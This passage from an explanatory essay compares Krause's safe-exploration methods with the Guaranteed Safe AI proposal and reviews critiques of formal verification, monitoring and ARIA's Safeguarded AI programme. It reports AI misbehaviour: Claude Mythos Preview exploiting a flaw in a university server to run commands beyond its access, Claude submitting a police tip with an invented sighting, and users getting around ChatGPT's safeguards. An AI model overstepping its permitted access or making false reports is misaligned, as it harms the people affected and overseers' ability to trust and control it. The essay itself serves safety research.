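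The smoothness assumption seems to fail most badly. An engineer can state it by choosing a distance between situations, such as the difference between the embeddings of two web pages. But a practice form and a real police form can look almost the same and have very different consequences. Suppose they are 0.01 apart, and submitting an invented tip has a safety value of 1 on the practice form and −1 on the real one. The Lipschitz constant must then be at least 200. With a lower bound of 0.6 and a threshold of 0, as in the earlier example, the safe distance is at most 0.003, so the learner could hardly generalise from one page to another.

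Behaviour can change abruptly too. In another case that Anthropic disclosed, Claude Mythos Preview could not reach a tool on a university's server that it needed for a scientific analysis. It found a flaw in the server's software and used it to run commands there. The task might have been routine if the tool had been available, and tests of that routine version would have been little help in predicting what the model would do when something went wrong.

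The environment also changes. Websites are updated, some people set traps for agents, and developers replace the models. Anthropic is sensibly modifying its training in response to these incidents, but measurements of the old model may not apply to the new one. SafeOpt, which never removes a setting from its safe set, would have to start again or use a rule for discarding old evidence.

The safe seed is the easiest assumption to satisfy. An agent that works offline on saved copies of web pages cannot send anything to the police. Anthropic moved in this direction when it turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations. But a web agent is mostly useful outside that seed, and expanding beyond it safely requires a smoothness that web pages lack.

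The assumptions fit better when the learner adjusts a control around the agent instead of the agent's individual actions. Suppose a monitoring program gives every form a risk score, and the agent may submit a form without human approval only if the score is below a threshold. Requiring human approval for every form is a reasonable safe seed if the reviewers are reliable. The company could then raise the threshold in small steps and audit a random sample of automatic submissions at each step. The company would have only one number to adjust, and the share of harmful submissions would usually change gradually because it is an average over many forms.

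A guarantee of this kind would cap the rate of harm but would not rule out any particular harmful act, and it would no longer hold if the agent or its environment changed. The auditors would also have to recognise harm. In the Philadelphia case, that meant noticing that Claude claimed to have seen someone "matching the description" when the page contained no description.

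## The Guaranteed Safe AI proposal compared with Krause's approach

Krause's algorithms check whether an action is safe before a machine tries it. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposes a similar check for far more capable systems. The 17 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, argue that tests alone cannot justify high confidence in a powerful AI system, because testers can miss serious failures. For example, OpenAI evaluated ChatGPT for months, but users got around its safeguards within a day of its release.

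### How the proposal works

The AI system does not act on the world directly. It proposes an action, which goes ahead only if it passes a check with three components:

- The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system affects the outside world.
- The safety specification is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable.
- The verifier produces checkable evidence that the system meets the specification, relative to the world model.

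Suppose an AI system manages a power grid and proposes to switch off a line for repairs. The world model predicts how much current would flow through the other lines for every plausible level of demand that day. The specification might require the chance of an overload to stay below one in a million. The line stays on unless the verifier can prove that the proposal meets this limit.

Formally, Dalrymple and colleagues describe the system by a policy π, a world model *m*, a specification ψ and a verifier *V*. For each state and action, *m* returns a set of probability distributions over what could happen next, rather than a single one, because the modellers may not know the right probabilities. The specification assigns the policy a value ψ(π, *m*) between 0 and 1, and the verifier calculates or estimates that value. In the grid example, the value could be the highest overload probability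 under any distribution in the set. The AI system itself can remain a black box, since verification does not depend on how it arrived at its proposal.

Each component has a scale, based on how much safety it would provide if it worked. The table gives examples from each.

| Component | Low level | Middle level | High level |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (0–5) | 1: a trained black-box simulator | 3: causal models that human experts have fully audited | 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical laws |
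| Safety specification (0–7) | 1: the intuitions of human judges | 3: hand-written rules for limited properties | 7: everything humans might want, in all contexts |
| Verifier (0–10) | 2: a standard set of tests | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran forever | 9: a sound upper limit on the probability of failure |

Dalrymple and colleagues think strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8 or above. Levels can vary within one system. For example, it might have a rigorous model of its sensors and a rougher model of the people around it.

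"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" concedes that all three components are hard to build. A model of human behaviour may have to sacrifice either accuracy or clarity, and a model with both would itself be a general AI. The paper suggests that the world model could instead list the ways a person might behave, and the verifier could require an action to be safe under each one. But fewer useful actions will pass as the list grows.

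The specification is also hard to write, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful can depend on many facts about the world, and people disagree about borderline cases. A simpler measure may track harm well until an AI system starts optimising for it, a problem known as Goodhart's law. The verifier's task is difficult too, since in 2024 proving even simple properties of ordinary software took highly specialised work.

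### How Krause's methods compare

Dalrymple and colleagues do not cite Krause's research. His name appears in their reference list only as an editor of a 2023 conference's proceedings. The comparison here is therefore an inference from the two bodies of work.

The parts of the Guaranteed Safe AI proposal correspond closely to parts of Krause's approach. In ActSafe, the learned model with error bars serves as the world model. Its range of plausible descriptions corresponds to the set of distributions that *m* returns, and a policy must be safe under all of them. Krause's constraint, such as *f*(*x*) ≥ *h*, is a specification at about level 3. The confidence check is the verifier. It reaches level 9 under SafeOpt's theorem, because δ is a proven limit on the probability of failure, but not with the usual shortcut of β = 2, because the theorem no longer applies.

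The two approaches differ most in when they need an adequate model. SafeOpt starts with a safe seed and improves its model by acting, so its guarantee covers the learning period. In Guaranteed Safe AI, the verifier needs an adequate world model before it can approve anything. The AI system may have learned its skills elsewhere, by any method, and the guarantee covers what it does once it is in use.

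Dalrymple and colleagues recommend a monitor that compares events with the world model's predictions and switches to a simpler backup system if the two diverge. SafeOpt has no such step, and its safe set never shrinks. Such a monitor could be added to Krause's methods for machines that wear out.

Guaranteed Safe AI is meant for a much wider range of systems, so people have to supply much more. An engineer using SafeOpt provides a safe seed, limits on smoothness and noise, and a threshold. For a household robot, one of the 2024 paper's examples, someone would have to describe different homes, the people in them and the ways the robot could hurt them. Dalrymple and colleagues want the specification to reflect how much risk society accepts, ideally after collective deliberation. That fits Krause's view that computer scientists cannot settle ethical questions alone.

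### The objection that the model may be wrong

The strongest objection to the proposal is that a proof about a model guarantees little about the world if the model is wrong. In *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024), Andrew Dickson illustrates this with the Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers used a verification tool to show that the lander's software would not fail because of its own bugs. They had no proof that the landing would succeed, or even that a faulty transistor would not stop the computer. By one analysis that Dickson cites, software accounts for about 20 percent of the risk of failure in Mars missions, so even perfect software would leave about 80 percent of the risk.

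Dickson thinks the most serious AI risks are much harder to model than a landing. He argues that predicting whether a new virus would harm people would require simulating a human body, with its 36 trillion cells, for years. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. Even with a perfect simulator, scientists would lack the measurements needed to set its starting state.

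He also says the proposal's advocates mostly promise a failure rate of zero. Agustín Martinez Suñe replied that the specification can include probabilities of harm. The 2024 paper supports Martinez Suñe on this point, but a probability calculated from a wrong model can also be wrong.

Nora Ammann, who co-authored the original proposal, defends it more fully in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* (2025). Her main reply is that a model can be vague and still be right, as when it correctly predicts that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees without giving the exact temperature. For a virus, she would ask only whether any of its proteins could get it into a human cell. If none could, the virus could not infect anyone. This test would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it would not require simulating a body.

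This makes the task smaller, though still very hard. It also doesn't cover another danger Dickson mentions, that someone could insert a harmful sequence directly into human DNA. Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who criticises the proposal in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, thinks the necessary biology would take "a thousand years of progress". Steve Omohundro, another co-author of the proposal, offers a more practical version in a comment on Ammann's post. A DNA synthesis machine would make only sequences on an approved list. Engineers would have to prove that the machine does this, and a biosafety board would decide what belongs on the list.

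Ammann's second reply is that a monitor can detect when the model is wrong. Hatfield-Dodds likes monitoring but argues that it would be pointless if one had a guarantee. That goes too far, because a guarantee that depends on a model is more useful when something also checks the model. The more serious problem is that a monitor must detect the error early enough to prevent harm. It can slow a car before it crashes, but it cannot recall a message that an agent has already sent.

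Ammann describes a design that partly solves this. The verifier approves an action only if a backup controller could still bring the system to safety afterwards. This works for a car that can pull over, but some harms, such as publishing a secret, cannot be undone.

Ammann also points out, as do Dalrymple and colleagues, that every approach to AI safety relies on assumptions about the world, and that their approach at least makes them explicit. Outsiders can then challenge the assumptions, which is an advantage, but this does not make them true. Dalrymple and colleagues estimate the effect of model errors with a simple formula. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is safe in the model is safe in reality for *n* steps with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε at 0.01 percent, this lower bound is 99 percent for 100 steps but 37 percent for 10,000. Renewing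 the approval frequently shortens each period but does not remove the accumulated risk, and someone still has to find a credible value for ε.

The least convincing reply in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* is that an AI system able to carry out complicated, dangerous plans would show that sufficiently accurate models are possible. Such a system only needs a model that is accurate about one plan that works, so its success wouldn't show that a verifier could have a model accurate about every plan it might approve.

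### Why the objection also applies to safe exploration

If an engineer sets *L* too low, SafeOpt's proof remains valid, but the learner can still try an unsafe setting. Ammann quotes machine learning researcher Tom Dietterich making the general point: "Safety in an open world cannot be proved". He argues that a proof would need a perfect measure of epistemic uncertainty, and that such a measure is impossible. SafeOpt uses its error bars to estimate this uncertainty.

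Krause's methods are less exposed to this objection because they rely on fewer assumptions about the world. An engineer can investigate *L* for a motor using physics and experiments. Each trial also produces a real measurement, which may reveal a mistake. But measuring one setting cannot prove that the next setting is safe.

Ammann accepts a similar limit on Guaranteed Safe AI. She considers it best suited to areas with solid science and no chaotic dynamics, such as power grids and supply chains. She does not think it promising for chatbots, because natural language is too open. She envisions many separate applications, each with its own guarantee. Her view is close to Krause's position that people can judge trustworthiness only in a specific application.

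Hatfield-Dodds complains that advocates cite narrow, well-understood areas to argue that the method is feasible, but cite frontier AI to argue that it is important. The criticism is fair, but a frontier model can also be used in a narrow area. For example, it could propose plans for a power grid, and a verifier could check them. The guarantee would cover the grid but not the model's conversation with its operator.

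### Guarantees from a mentor or a sample of prompts

Some recent work tries to do without a detailed world model. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) give the learner a mentor instead. Russell also co-authored this paper.

Plaut and colleagues start from a problem they call "Heaven or Hell". A learner has two untried actions, one leading to high rewards forever and the other to low ones. If nothing it has seen distinguishes them, no algorithm can guarantee a good choice. Some earlier methods avoid the problem by assuming that the learner knows a safe policy, returns regularly to its starting point and observes the cost of unsafe behaviour, according to *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (2024). Plaut and colleagues drop these assumptions. Their learner asks a mentor to show it what to do in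 unfamiliar situations and acts alone in familiar ones.

They prove that over *T* steps both the expected number of questions and the expected regret grow more slowly than *T*. Regret is the reward the mentor would have earned minus the reward the learner earned. The learner therefore asks questions less often over time, while its average performance approaches the mentor's. This matters for irreversible mistakes because a learner that makes one early can lose reward at every later step. A single run could still end in disaster, because the theorem limits only an average over possible runs.

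It can also take a very long time to become useful. The bound on regret grows as *T* to the power (2*n* + 1)/(2*n* + 2), where *n* is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, the average regret per step falls to 0.1 after 10,000 steps if *n* is 1, but only after 10⁴² steps if *n* is 20. The learner also has to assume that similar situations call for similar actions. That assumption fails for an agent that uses the web, as SafeOpt's smoothness assumption does, because a practice form and a police form can look alike.

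Gagandeep Singh, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, works with language models directly. His team defines a distribution of prompts, such as questions that differ only in which demographic group they mention, then samples from it and calculates limits on how often the model gives an unacceptable answer. As with the tests described earlier, 300 independent samples without a biased answer would put the true rate of biased answers below about 1 percent, with 95 percent confidence.

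This is a quantitative guarantee for a large language model that does not require understanding the model's internal workings. But it applies only to the chosen distribution of prompts, which has the same weakness as a world model because real users may behave differently. The guarantee also does not limit the harm from a prompt an attacker has carefully selected.

### What cheaper proofs change

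Recent progress has helped the verifier more than any other part of Guaranteed Safe AI. In November 2026, OpenAI released an AI-generated disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which held that a short path of edges connects any two corners of a high-dimensional polyhedron. The researcher Sophie Huiberts reported the result that month in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!*, and the mathematician Gil Kalai reported it in *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False*. Lean, a program that checks every logical step, verified the proof. People can therefore trust such a proof without trusting the AI that wrote it, as the verifier requires.

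But the conjecture already had an exact statement that mathematicians agreed on, and nobody had to ask whether it described the real world correctly. For a power grid, someone must write a world model and a specification before there is anything to prove. An AI system can use Lean to check whether a proof is valid, but Lean can't detect that engineers left a transformer out of the grid model. If the proof accounts for 30 percent of the work on a safety guarantee, automating it completely saves at most 30 percent of that work.

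Dickson anticipated this in 2024, when he accepted that AI would help with proofs but doubted that it would help as much with modelling. Ammann is more optimistic and expects AI assistants to suggest improvements to models and find cases that people have overlooked. That seems plausible, since AI is already good at similar work on software. Because an assistant could introduce mistakes or act against its users, she still wants people to be able to audit the models, and faster proofs do not speed up that audit.

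Software is the best case because the program's code and the rules of its programming language already supply much of the model. In a project described in the talk *Provably Safe AI*, researchers extracted an addition algorithm from a neural network, rewrote it in Python and proved that it adds all numbers correctly, including those outside the training data. The specification for addition is trivial, but someone still has to define what counts as secure for a web browser.

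The British research agency ARIA funds work on these tools through Safeguarded AI, a programme that Dalrymple led. In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the necessary AI capabilities because it expected many of them to arrive soon anyway. It redirected £18 million to the programme's tools, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2*. The agency also now considers timely international agreement on using such checks less likely, and has turned towards making society more resilient. The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* (2026). These are sensible places to start because engineers can specify much of what a program or chip should do. The programme has not provided a guarantee for a frontier model.

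Making proofs easier to produce would help Krause's methods less, since Sui and colleagues already proved SafeOpt's theorem in 2015. AI might find a tighter formula for β, which would let the learner explore less cautiously, but the engineer would still need a value of *L* that is right for her machine.
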